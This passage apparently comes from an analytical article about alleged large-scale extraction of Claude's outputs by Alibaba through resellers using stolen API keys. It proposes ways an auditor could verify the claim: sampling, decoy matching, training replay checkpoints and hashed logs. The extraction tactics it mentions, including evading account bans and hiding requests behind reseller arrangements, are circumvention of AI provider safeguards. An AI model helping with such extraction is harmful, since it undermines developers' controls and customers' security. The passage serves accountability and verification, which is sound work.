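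Some details are also embarrassing to the developers. OpenAI acknowledged a bug that let users take encrypted data from one conversation and decrypt it in another. Anthropic told its customers that resellers had been using API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and that banning a pool of thousands of accounts had not stopped Alibaba. A company inventing a story to impress legislators and customers would probably leave out its own failures, so these admissions make it more likely that the extraction happened. They are weaker evidence for the attributions, where a mistake would do the developers little harm.

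### An audit with access to both sides

A proper check would require an auditor with confidential access to the developer's logs and the accused lab's training records. Neither company would need to see the other's data.

The auditor could begin by checking the developer's count. The auditor would draw 400 exchanges at random from those attributed to a lab and use the underlying evidence to judge whether each one came from that lab. If 20 came from someone else, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about 2 percentage points. For the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, that would mean about 7.5 million were wrongly included. Anthropic could commission this check now, because it needs no cooperation from China. The check would not cover some business customers whose agreements mean Anthropic doesn't keep their text. Anthropic reports that one reseller platform used such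 an arrangement to hide its users' requests.

In the second step, the auditor would search the lab's training data for 10,000 of the attributed exchanges and 10,000 decoys, which are answers that Claude wrote to similar prompts but that never left Anthropic. Suppose 3,200 of the real exchanges matched and only 4 of the decoys did. The decoys would show how often matches arise by chance or because Claude tends to repeat itself, so almost all of the 3,200 must have come from the exchanges. A third sample, of answers that ordinary customers had posted online, would show how much of Claude's text the lab had picked up from the web.

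Exact matching would miss text the lab had edited, so the auditor would have to look for long shared runs of words. For coding tasks, it could compare the sequence of commands. Grades are harder to match, since a score of 7 out of 10 looks the same whoever gave it, but the auditor could search for the drafts together with their grades.

The lab might also hide the incriminating dataset and show the auditor a clean one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a defence. The lab saves copies of the model during training and records the data used between them. The auditor picks a stretch of training, restarts from the earlier copy with the declared data and checks that the result roughly matches the later copy. If the lab had left out a large set of Claude's answers, the two would not match. Repeating a few short stretches takes far less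 computation than training the model again, but the lab must have kept the records.

The main obstacle is that a guilty lab has no incentive to agree to an audit and an innocent one has only a moderate incentive. The lab would have to show its most valuable secrets to an auditor that a competitor had helped choose, and Chinese law could forbid it from transferring some of the data. Using an auditor from a third country who works on the lab's premises and reports only the match rates would reduce both problems. A lab that wanted to clear its name with foreign customers might accept those terms.

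Meanwhile, the developers could easily make their logs verifiable later by publishing cryptographic hashes, short codes that change completely if anyone alters the files they were made from. Anthropic could do this today for its logs of each campaign without revealing their contents. If a court or an auditor examined the logs years later, anyone could confirm that they were the ones Anthropic held when it made the accusation.
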